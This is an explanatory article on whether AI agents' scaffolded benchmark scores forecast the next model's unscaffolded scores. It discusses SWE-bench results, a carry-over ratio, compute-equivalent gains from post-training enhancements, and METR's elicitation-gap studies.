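# Scaffolded performance as a forecast of the next model's capability

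## The claim and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. To open a file, run a command or check whether its answer worked, it needs other software, called a scaffold or harness. A model often scores much higher on a hard task in an elaborate scaffold than in a simple one. Later models also tend to score higher than earlier ones in the same simple scaffold. Some engineers therefore treat the score a model reaches today with a lot of scaffolding as a forecast of what the next model will reach with very little. If they are right, a good scaffold gives a preview of capabilities that will soon be cheap and common, which would be useful to companies planning products and governments worried about misuse.

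Anthropic uses "agent" for a model together with its scaffold, which it describes as software that writes the model's prompts, turns its output into actions, and puts the result of each action into the next prompt. Many scaffolds do more. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds using results from a public leaderboard of agents, also list memory management, calls to other models, rounds of self-critique and voting among several answers. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, whereas a new model generation has new weights. Developers choose their own version numbers, and successive releases may differ by a little or a lot, so "the next model" here means the release that replaces the current one in a developer's line or, for questions about the whole field, the next model to take the lead.

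### One bug, two scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project from just before its developers fixed the bug. It succeeds if its repaired code passes the tests that came with the developers' fix, which it never sees.

Anthropic describes one such repair by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The scaffold consisted of a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model looked through the project's files, wrote a small script to reproduce the bug, ran it and saw the failure. It then edited the source code and ran the script again. After 12 steps it submitted its change, and the hidden tests passed. The prompt suggested an approach, but the scaffold let the model choose how to move from one step to the next. A minimal scaffold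 like this one gives the model a few general tools and runs it in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. Engineers often call this a ReAct loop, after a 2022 prompting method that alternates reasoning with action.

A strong scaffold might split work on the same bug into steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) mentions separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying. Scaffolds also commonly make several complete attempts and keep one. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* quotes Anthropic on a set-up in which a scoring model picks the best of several parallel attempts. These additions use extra inference compute, meaning computation spent running the model rather than training it. The difference in score can be large. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues solved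 about 33% of the problems in their own simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model solved 62.2%.

### Three claims

People who say models "outgrow" their scaffolds may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

The weakest version is an absorption claim, which holds that some later model will do without a scaffold whatever a scaffold makes possible now. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models absorb the functions of the harness into their weights and that engineers then delete what the model has absorbed. McAteer's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose team reportedly deleted 80% of its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. In Anthropic's interview series *Office Hours*, Rahul Sengottuvelu of the finance company Ramp described repeatedly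 removing scaffolding because "the model has just outgrown the harness". These are accounts of deletions that worked, from people who had no reason to count the scaffolding that stayed. Gundlach and colleagues think it less likely that future models will stop needing advanced scaffolds, and expect scaffolds to matter at least as much as they do now. These views don't fully conflict, since a later model could match today's scaffolded agent unaided and still gain from a new scaffold of its own. As a forecast, the absorption claim is flawed because it gives no date, so a capability that has failed to arrive could always arrive later.

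The sharper, next-model claim is that the next model's score with a minimal scaffold will be close to the current model's score with the best one. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, made a similar claim on a podcast that Versolexis transcribed. He said scaffolding might improve performance by 10–20%, and then "the gain is wiped out with the next model". This could mean that the next model reaches the old scaffolded score by itself, or that the old scaffold no longer adds anything to the next model. Suppose a model scores 30 with a minimal scaffold and 50 with the best one. A successor that scores 50 with the minimal scaffold and 70 with the best one fits only the first reading, while one that scores 40 with both fits only the second. The forecast depends on the first reading, which is not a safe assumption. In software engineering, new models with minimal scaffolds have historically not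 matched the previous generation's best agent, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The timing claim goes further. It holds that the lag, the time between a scaffolded model first reaching a score and a later model reaching it with a minimal scaffold, is regular enough to predict when a capability will arrive. Cherny advises founders to build for the model of six months from now, and Sengottuvelu aims three to six months ahead. That may be good advice for a software company, which loses little if the model arrives late, but a safety plan that depends on the date needs a more reliable forecast.

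One published forecast gives a reason to doubt the claim. According to Apollo Research's summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) projects a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with strong scaffolds and January 2028 with basic ones, an implied lag of 22 months. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the corresponding dates are December 2026 and June 2027, six months apart. These are projections, not observed lags. Apollo Research attributes the smaller gap on Cybench to the fact that few people had yet tried hard to raise scores there. If that is right, the lag depends partly on how much work people have put into scaffolds for a given test, which may have little to do with how fast models improve.

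### The carry-over ratio

The next-model claim is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Write B for a model's score with a minimal scaffold and A for its score with the best available scaffold. The carry-over ratio is then

(B_next − B_now) / (A_now − B_now)

The test uses a ratio, which divides the rise in the minimal-scaffold score from the current model to the next by the gain the best scaffold gave the current model, both in percentage points. A ratio of 1 means that the next model with a minimal scaffold matches the current model's best scaffolded score. If the ratio is below 1, the next model scores lower than that and the forecast was too optimistic, while a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too cautious. A ratio of 0 means that the minimal-scaffold score did not improve.

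In an invented example, the previous model scores 20 with a minimal scaffold and the current model scores 30. The current model scores 50 with the best scaffold, so the forecast for the next model with a minimal scaffold is 50. The next model actually scores 48. It gained 18 points over the current model, while the scaffold had added 20, so the ratio is 18/20, or 0.9, and the forecast missed by 2 points. The miss always equals the scaffold's gain multiplied by the ratio's distance from 1 (here 20 × 0.1), so the same ratio means a larger miss when the scaffold added more.

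A forecast can be nearly right about the score but wrong by a factor of two about the date, as this example shows. If a new model comes out every six months, a minimal scaffold reaches 48 after one release but takes at least another six months to reach 50.

The ratio is also meaningless when the scaffold adds almost nothing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far richer one. The difference of 0.8 points is four problems out of 500. A single score at this level has a standard error of nearly two points from chance alone, so the ratio would be dividing by a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

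Scores near the top of a test cause a different difficulty, because each further point there tends to be harder to gain. Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by converting each score p to its logit, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. In the middle of the range the conversion hardly matters, and the ratio in the invented example stays at about 0.9. For a model that scores 80 alone and 95 with a scaffold, followed by one that scores 92 alone, the ratio is 0.8 in points but only 0.68 in logits. Both difficulties suggest taking the ratio from tests with room left at the top. (A scaffold's gain can also be expressed as the extra training compute that would have the same effect.)

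### The plain trend as a rival

The scaffold forecast can be tested by comparing it with a straight line through past minimal-scaffold scores, which rise from one model to the next whether or not anyone builds a scaffold. In the invented example, the line runs from 20 to 30 and predicts 40 for the next model. That model scored 48, so the line missed by 8 points and the scaffold forecast missed by 2. This smaller error supports the scaffold forecast. The carry-over ratio of 0.9 doesn't do so on its own, because a ratio close to 1 can also occur when the trend predicts just as well. A leading indicator has to contain information that the trend lacks, or the work of finding the best scaffold doesn't improve the forecast.

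If the best scaffold had reached only 40, the two forecasts would have been identical and no result could have distinguished between them. The forecasts are likely to be close in practice, because scaffolds and model upgrades often add similar amounts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across different scaffolds, a spread of 20 points. In one fixed minimal scaffold, scores rose 24 points over more than one release, from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. Two quantities of about the same size will have a ratio near 1 fairly often, even if neither influences the other.

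The trend has to account for release dates, not just the order of releases. If the scores of 20 and 30 were six months apart and the next model took a full year, the straight line would predict 50, as the scaffold did. A straight line is also not the best available trend. Pimpale and colleagues tested several methods on 38 models, fitting each method to earlier releases and checking it against later ones. An S-shaped curve from release date to benchmark score had a typical error of 12.5 points for the leading models. The error fell to 9.5 points when they first predicted a model's Elo rating, a chess-style score based on people's votes between chatbot answers, and then predicted the benchmark score from that. The six benchmarks did not test agents, so the figures apply only loosely here. They do suggest that a scaffold forecast within ten points of the actual score is not yet much evidence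 that scaffolds predict better than trends.

A fair test needs many pairs of models on several benchmarks, because one win would not be enough evidence. It also needs the value of A from before the next model came out. People keep improving scaffolds for older models, so using a score from after the release would give the forecast the benefit of hindsight.

### What "minimal" has to mean

A should be the best result from several scaffolds, which is the approach Gundlach and colleagues recommend to leaderboard designers who want to measure a system's maximum capability. The scaffold behind A will therefore differ from model to model, a drawback that Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge in their own forecast for strong scaffolds. B, by contrast, has to come from the same loop at both dates. Otherwise, the ratio will reflect improvements in the loop as well as in the model.

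Suppose that in the invented example the evaluators tidied up their minimal scaffold between the two tests, and that this accounted for 6 of the next model's 48 points. With the original scaffold, the model would have scored 42. The ratio would then be 0.6 instead of 0.9. The scaffold forecast would miss by 8 points and the plain trend by 2, so the plain trend would be the more accurate forecast.

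Six points is a reasonable figure, since the scores of two minimal scaffolds have differed by more than that. Anthropic's two-tool scaffold scored 49% with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Pimpale and colleagues obtained about 33% with three tools and a model of the same name. The upgrade may explain part of the difference, and so may run length. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run at 50 messages, while Anthropic let the model continue until it finished or filled its context, and many successful runs took hundreds of turns.

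Evaluators change their loops for good reasons. SWE-bench's maintainers run all models in one bare loop with only a command line, but they warn that results from the loop's first and second major versions are not necessarily comparable. The first version extracts commands from the model's text, while the second uses the model's built-in format for calling tools. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly after a major upgrade of the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. It re-ran key models in the new version, which is the right remedy as long as the older model in the comparison is among them.

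Keeping the loop fixed forever would also bias the comparison. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, Gundlach and colleagues found that the same change of scaffold improved some models and made others worse. A loop from 2024 may therefore suit a 2024 model better than its successor. As a compromise, Epoch AI offers file-editing tools in the formats used by the two leading providers of coding models. Those formats have lasted through several generations with only minor changes.

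Even in an identical loop, models can use different amounts of computation. Newer reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they act, and may consider several repairs in a single turn, where an older model needed a scaffold to make it try again. Epoch AI limits each task to two million tokens (word fragments) of new input and output, but models almost never reach that limit, so the amount of reasoning can still vary widely between models.

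## Measuring a scaffold's gain in training compute and in time

Percentage points are an awkward unit for a scaffold's gain. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on SWE-bench Verified may reflect very different improvements, and neither figure indicates how long developers would need to achieve the same thing with a better model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute for a plain model to match the improved one. A gain of 5 on a given test means that the improvement is worth as much as five times the training compute. Since training compute grows at a roughly known rate, anyone can convert the gain into a length of time, which the timing claim requires.

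### The four-step definition

Davidson and colleagues studied post-training enhancements, a wider class than scaffolds. It covers any technique that improves a model after its main training run, including tools, prompts, methods of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on selected data. Their definition has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
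2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide the two. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Step 3 is the difficult one because it may require a larger model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues used only existing results, searching the papers that introduced each enhancement for a small, enhanced model that scored higher than a large, plain one. If the large model had 20 times the training compute and still scored lower, a plain model would need more than 20 times the small model's compute to match it, so the gain exceeds 20. Most of their figures are therefore lower bounds. Where the large model scored slightly higher, they used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a rough estimate. Where a paper tested enough model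 sizes, they could fit a curve of score against compute and read C′ off it.

A lower bound of this kind applies only to the benchmark it came from. When a benchmark allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest gain, and inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well. The figure can therefore overstate the gain on most other tasks, even if it understates the gain on its own benchmark.

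Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, is a good example. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Davidson and colleagues estimate its training compute at 1.5 × 10²² operations, of which fine-tuning accounted for only about 0.1%. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 20 times as many. Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, which puts the gain from the tools at more than 20 times its training compute. On another set of question-answering tests, it beat a model with about 7 times its compute, so the lower bound there is only about 7. The tools brought no significant improvement on translation, even though they included a translation system. The larger models also differed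 from Toolformer in their design and training data, so the tools may not explain all of the difference in scores.

### Gains and costs in 2023

The results cover techniques from about 2020 to 2023. They give the one-time compute for fine-tuning as a share of the original training compute, and the compute for running the enhanced model as a multiple of the inference compute it would use without the enhancement.

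| Type of enhancement | Estimated gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Above 20 for Toolformer; above 13 for a web browser; above 43 for text retrieval on one dataset | About 0.01% to 3.3% | 1 to 1.1 |
| Prompting | Above 26 for solved examples in the prompt; above 9 for step-by-step reasoning | None | About 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolding | Above 10 for the LATS agent on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
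| Choosing among answers | Above 26 for a model that rates 100 candidates; about 6 for AlphaCode's selection of programs | About 0.05% to 0.45% | 200 for rating candidates; under 2 for AlphaCode |
| Better fine-tuning data | About 5 for cleaned scientific text; about 10 for learning from a larger model; above 3,900 for following instructions | About 0.3% to 10% | 1 |

Epoch AI, which collaborated on the study, puts the typical gain between 5 and 30. The figure of 3,900 is an outlier because it comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to produce answers that people prefer, and it was measured by how often people preferred those answers. InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language benchmarks. The one-time costs are low enough for many people outside the leading companies to improve a model after its release, so Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers leave a safety buffer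 for future enhancements.

Scaffolding is the type that matters most here, and it has the least evidence. Davidson and colleagues described several scaffolds but could quantify the gain from only one. Many agents browse the web, run code or store memories. A bare model can do none of these things, so no amount of extra training would let it match those agents, and C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead, such as a minimal scaffold with a strong one.

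The exception was LATS, short for Language Agent Tree Search. It explores a branching set of possible actions, such as writing a piece of code and testing it. It scores each branch using the test results, the model's own evaluation and its reflections on earlier failures, then uses these scores to decide where to search next. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with basic prompting. Davidson and colleagues relied on outside estimates that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so they put the gain from LATS at more than 10 times. To estimate how much more compute LATS takes to run, they counted eight levels of search with five candidates each and two model calls per candidate, or 80 calls in place of one. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, gives about 168 times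 and reports that the developers of LATS confirmed this figure.

Even the gain of 10 depends on the choice of baseline. Lifland and colleagues list four published scores for plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, so the bound holds against three of the four scores and just fails against the highest.

The same scores allow a rough test of the next-model claim, although they come from single answers and not from a minimal scaffold. GPT-3.5 alone scored 48.1%, and the four GPT-4 scores average 79%. With LATS as the best scaffold, the carry-over ratio is 0.8. But LATS appeared in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4, so nobody could have used it to forecast GPT-4's score. CodeT, from July 2022, was available in time. It has a model write tests for its own candidate programs and uses them to pick the best one. CodeT raised the score of an earlier OpenAI coding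 model from 47.0% to 65.8%. If GPT-4 counts as that model's successor, the ratio is 1.06 with OpenAI's own GPT-4 score of 67% and 1.7 with the average of 79%. A forecast from CodeT would have been about 1 point below OpenAI's score and 13 points below the average.

Davidson and colleagues also revised down their estimated gain of 9 for step-by-step reasoning. That estimate came from a model family whose largest model had too little training data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. Using results from models that probably did not have this problem, they estimated gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless.

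Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) later applied the measure to early reasoning models. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Estimates for several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the improvement in Anthropic's models to reasoning training and half to longer thinking at run time. This split is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

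### From a gain to a date

If training compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A plain model catches up when this growth equals the scaffold's gain, so

t = ln(gain) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At fivefold growth, a gain of 10 equals ln(10)/ln(5), or about 1.4 years. Across the interval, the result ranges only from 1.3 to 1.7 years.

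The next model also benefits from better algorithms and data, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of this effect vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author, Anson Ho, warns that the guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate above that interval. Multiplying Ho's figures by the fivefold growth in compute gives combined growth of 50 times per year, with a range from 10 to 250. The table shows how many months of progress a scaffold's gain is worth at these rates.

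| Combined yearly growth | Gain of 5 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (compute only) | 12 | 17 | 25 |
| 10× (software at 2×) | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 50× (software at 10×) | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 250× (software at 50×) | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A gain of 10 therefore corresponds to about seven months of progress on the best guess, and five months to a year on the wider range. Cherny advises building for the model of six months from now. At 50-fold annual growth, six months would make up for a gain of about 7, which is within the typical range for 2023. At fivefold growth, which counts compute alone, six months would make up for a gain of only 2.2. Pimpale and colleagues projected a gap of 22 months between strong and basic scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, which would correspond to a gain of about 19 at fivefold growth but about 1,300 at 50-fold growth. The growth rate is far too uncertain for the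 formula to predict a release date.

Either growth rate may also not apply to the next model. The fivefold trend follows the models with the most training compute, which are not always the most capable. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the fivefold trend would have implied about 56 times. At the slower pace, compute growth alone would have taken more than five years to match a gain of 10. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and relied on better post-training, which the compute trend doesn't capture. It expected later models to return to the old trend.

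Adding software progress corrects for some of this, but Ho's guess of 10 times per year includes improvements in post-training, so a technique that began as an enhancement may count towards both the gain and the growth rate. The rate may also not be constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Using a rate from before that change would overestimate the lag.

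### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

The formula treats a scaffold's gain as if it came from a larger model, but a larger model usually improves at many tasks, while an enhancement may help with only a few. Toolformer's calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic. Converted at 50-fold growth, Toolformer's gain put it nine months ahead on mathematics, but it had no lead on translation. Its mathematics score would therefore not be a reliable forecast of its successors' general performance. Agent scaffolds probably help more broadly, since planning and correcting errors are useful in many kinds of work, but a high score on one benchmark still forecasts performance only on that benchmark.

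A very large gain can also mean that scores on the benchmark rise slowly with training compute. If ten times the compute adds only one point, a scaffold that adds three points gets a gain of 1,000. Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text, had an estimated gain of 1,700 on a mathematics benchmark. When it also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimate rose to 1.2 million. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this would put Minerva almost nine years ahead of plain models. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high and blame the straight line they fitted between scores and the logarithm of compute, but slowly rising scores can produce very large gains even without that line.

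The gain also depends on the size of the model. In the 2023 results, step-by-step reasoning usually helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer did not learn to use their tools well. For scaffolds, *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that the advantage of complex ones generally shrinks as models get stronger, but *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites studies with results in both directions. If the gain changes with size, its definition becomes ambiguous, because the extra compute a plain model needs to match the enhanced one no longer equals the compute a developer could save by using the enhancement on a smaller model.

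Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, showed how much this can matter, though for training methods and not scaffolds. They trained small models using the older LSTM design and the Transformer, on which current language models are based. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one, so they treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. They also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. The same series of models can show rapid progress against one baseline and none against another. A scaffold's gain likewise always depends on what the plain model was given.

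One also cannot simply multiply the gains of several enhancements. In the same study, the separate gains from several changes in training multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. Davidson and colleagues expected similarly diminishing returns from enhancements, though they had too little data to check. HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, is one contrary case. Lifland and colleagues estimated a gain there of about 4 for ReAct prompting, about 400 for LATS, and about 1,850 for both together, slightly more than the product of 1,600. All of these estimates rest on a slope between two models, so the difference is probably noise.

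Inference compute is the most serious complication for the forecast. The gain counts only training compute, so a scaffold that makes 168 calls to a model has the same gain as an equally accurate one that makes two. Some of that gain comes from the extra attempts. The coding model that CodeT improved solved 47.0% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 92.1% when any correct program among 100 attempts counted. The model could already write a correct program for most problems, so a scaffold mainly had to find it. This is a plausible reason for optimism about the forecast, because a better model may only have to produce on the first try what its predecessor produced occasionally. But a reasoning model's first try can also take a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, extended thinking increased the output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10 to 20 times.

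Using more compute does not guarantee a better score, either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one model that scored 57.8% on a terminal benchmark in one scaffold and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens. A gain is useful for a forecast only if the inference compute behind both scores is known.

### A forecast of enhancements

Lifland, Becker and Campos used the gains to estimate how quickly enhancements improve. They did this work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced models. They wanted to know how capable a model from one year might become with enhancements from later years, because once someone steals a model or releases its weights, other people can keep adding better tools and scaffolds to it.

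They began with the estimates by Davidson and colleagues, added several techniques and reduced most of the gains to what they considered typical of an "average task". For instance, they reduced the web browser's gain from about 20 on question answering to 8, because the browser seemed much less useful for other tasks. They then judged how well each technique combined with earlier ones of the same type. Because Toolformer's tools overlapped with earlier ones, they raised its gain of 7 to the power of 0.3 before multiplying, which increased the total for tools from 9 to only 16.

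The last step combines the five types of enhancement. They sorted the totals from highest to lowest, C₀ to C₄, and calculated

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6

The exponents reduce the contribution of every type after the largest. In October 2023 the totals in the table were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total gain of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them together would give more than 860 million.

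The total gain rose about tenfold per year. This rate depends heavily on M, which Lifland and colleagues chose largely by judgment. With M at 0.3 the yearly factor is about 4, and with M at 0.8 it is about 40. Anthropic's informal estimate is lower still, at a factor of 3 per year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses that estimate, but Epoch AI points out that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

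The scaffolding part of the trend is especially weak. Its total rose from 2 in July 2022 to 44 in October 2023, but most of the increase came from LATS, which raised it from 7 to 44. LATS also uses 168 times the normal inference compute, which exceeds the limit of 100 times that Lifland and colleagues had set for an enhancement. They acknowledge that growing compute budgets bias the trend upward, although they expected missing techniques to roughly offset this. They ask readers not to take the tenfold rate too seriously, and recommend that future work mostly measure performance directly instead of converting it into compute.

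Their estimate concerns an old model with ever better enhancements, whereas the scaffold forecast concerns a new model with hardly any, but the two are connected. If enhancements add a factor of 10 per year to an old model while plain new models gain a factor of 50, the new models overtake the old one fairly soon. If enhancements added a factor of 40, the new models would barely gain on it, and a forecaster who kept updating the old model's best score might wait years for a plain model to reach it. A forecast made from the best score on a fixed date avoids this problem. The trend also cannot continue forever on one model. Lifland and colleagues think that no practical set of enhancements would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

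### Scaffolds on a public leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues (2026) measured the value of scaffolds by cost instead of training compute. Their data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and running cost of agents. It covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, on benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific work and other tasks. Most benchmarks have results from a specialist scaffold designed for that benchmark and from a common generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

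For each scaffold, they plotted the lowest cost at which it reached a given accuracy. On CORE-Bench Hard, the cost of reaching the same accuracy sometimes differed between scaffolds by a factor of about 100. The differences were smaller and less regular on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Gundlach and colleagues equate the factor of 100 with roughly two years of progress, because they estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold each year. The earlier formula gives ln(100)/ln(10) = 2.

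The estimated time again depends on the rate chosen. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues that puts the algorithmic part of the price decline at about 3 times per year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a factor of 100 takes more than four years. Two years is the better estimate for a customer waiting for prices to fall, but it applies only to the largest differences in the data. The factor of 100 is also a saving at equal accuracy, which is not the same as a lag between a scaffolded model and a later model with a minimal scaffold.

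Across all the benchmarks, most specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether the model or the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores. The benchmark and the price of a run explained about half of it, and adding the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the model did. This result needs some caution because most of the scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's.

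The effects also varied from model to model. Across the full data, uniform improvements and mixed effects were about equally common. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own work made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, where a change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order in both scaffolds, compared with 50% by chance alone. On CORE-Bench Hard, the order of the models tended to reverse when they moved from the specialist scaffold to Claude Code. This variation is a direct problem for the scaffold forecast, because if a scaffold's gain depends on how well it happens to suit one model, a large part of the gain may reflect that match rather than a capability that the next model is about to acquire.

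Gundlach and colleagues measure all gains against one generalist scaffold that already gives the model tools, and they acknowledge that the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Specialist scaffolds may also suit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. The data do not show which parts of a scaffold were responsible for its effect. They also cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds are improving, so they cannot be used to test whether a later model reaches an earlier model's scaffolded score.

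Their expectation that scaffolds will remain at least as important as now is therefore a judgment, not a finding. They expect companies to use more inference compute to design scaffolds and to build more complicated systems of several models for long tasks. They also suspect that developers can improve a model and its scaffold together, which might explain why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. But they allow that little room for improvement may be left. In that case, scaffolds would bring a short burst of gains as developers settle on the best existing designs, and little after that.

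## How large the elicitation gap is and whether it shrinks in stronger models

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score as tested and its score with the best elicitation. Nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would achieve, so studies estimate the gap by running the same model in several scaffolds. The scaffold forecast assumes that the next model will gain exactly this much in a minimal scaffold. If today's scaffolds add only a point or two, the forecast implies that the next model will barely improve.

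### What training and scaffolding added to GPT-4

METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do, estimated the gap for GPT-4 in 2024. It had access to the base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, and to two released versions, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools. METR could therefore compare the gains from this post-training with the gains from its own improvements to the scaffold.

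The test had 195 tasks in 12 groups, including small programming jobs, repairs to broken servers, GAIA questions and a few security exercises. Questions and reasoning problems made up about 60% of the weight. METR's basic scaffold gave the model a short prompt and let it run system commands and Python code. With this scaffold, the base model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 30%.

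METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three steps. First, it switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. Next, it added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images. Finally, it had the model generate eight possible actions at a time, and the scaffold chose the one rated highest by a reward model (a model that scores outputs, here trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions). The final score was 38%. The 30% and 38% scores each have an uncertainty of ±6 points, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

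OpenAI's post-training added about three times as many points as METR's scaffold work, and about as many as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. This suggests the developer's next training run matters more than an outsider's scaffold. A developer can change all of a model's weights, while METR could only write software around the model and use OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service. If another training run had added close to 25 points, a forecast of 38% for the next model would have been far too low.

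However, the comparison favors training, because a base model has never learned to follow instructions and METR spent only a day or two on prompts to help it. A developer can turn a base model into a usable assistant only once, so later training runs may not add as much. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated all the differences, because METR included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in the group.

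The 8 points for scaffolds could equally be too low, since METR left many obvious techniques untried. More tokens per task would probably not have helped, because scores had leveled off by the 500,000-token limit. Extra software did not always help either, as AutoGPT (a well-known public agent) and a public version of the ReAct loop both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

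### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

By 2026, AI companies had put a great deal of work into scaffolds for programming, and skeptics asked why METR still used its own. That February, METR compared the companies' scaffolds with its own by measuring agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and in Claude Code, which adds longer prompts, to-do lists and subagents that can search code or plan. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

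METR bootstrapped each comparison, recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in most samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the Claude comparison is between a minimal scaffold and a more elaborate one. Codex is itself a fairly simple loop with a better file editor, and Triframe is more complicated.

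METR gave each model the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Performance in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off at 8 million, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may work better in Codex. It doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large gain. Its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were also rough, and it thought that small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, might improve results moderately.

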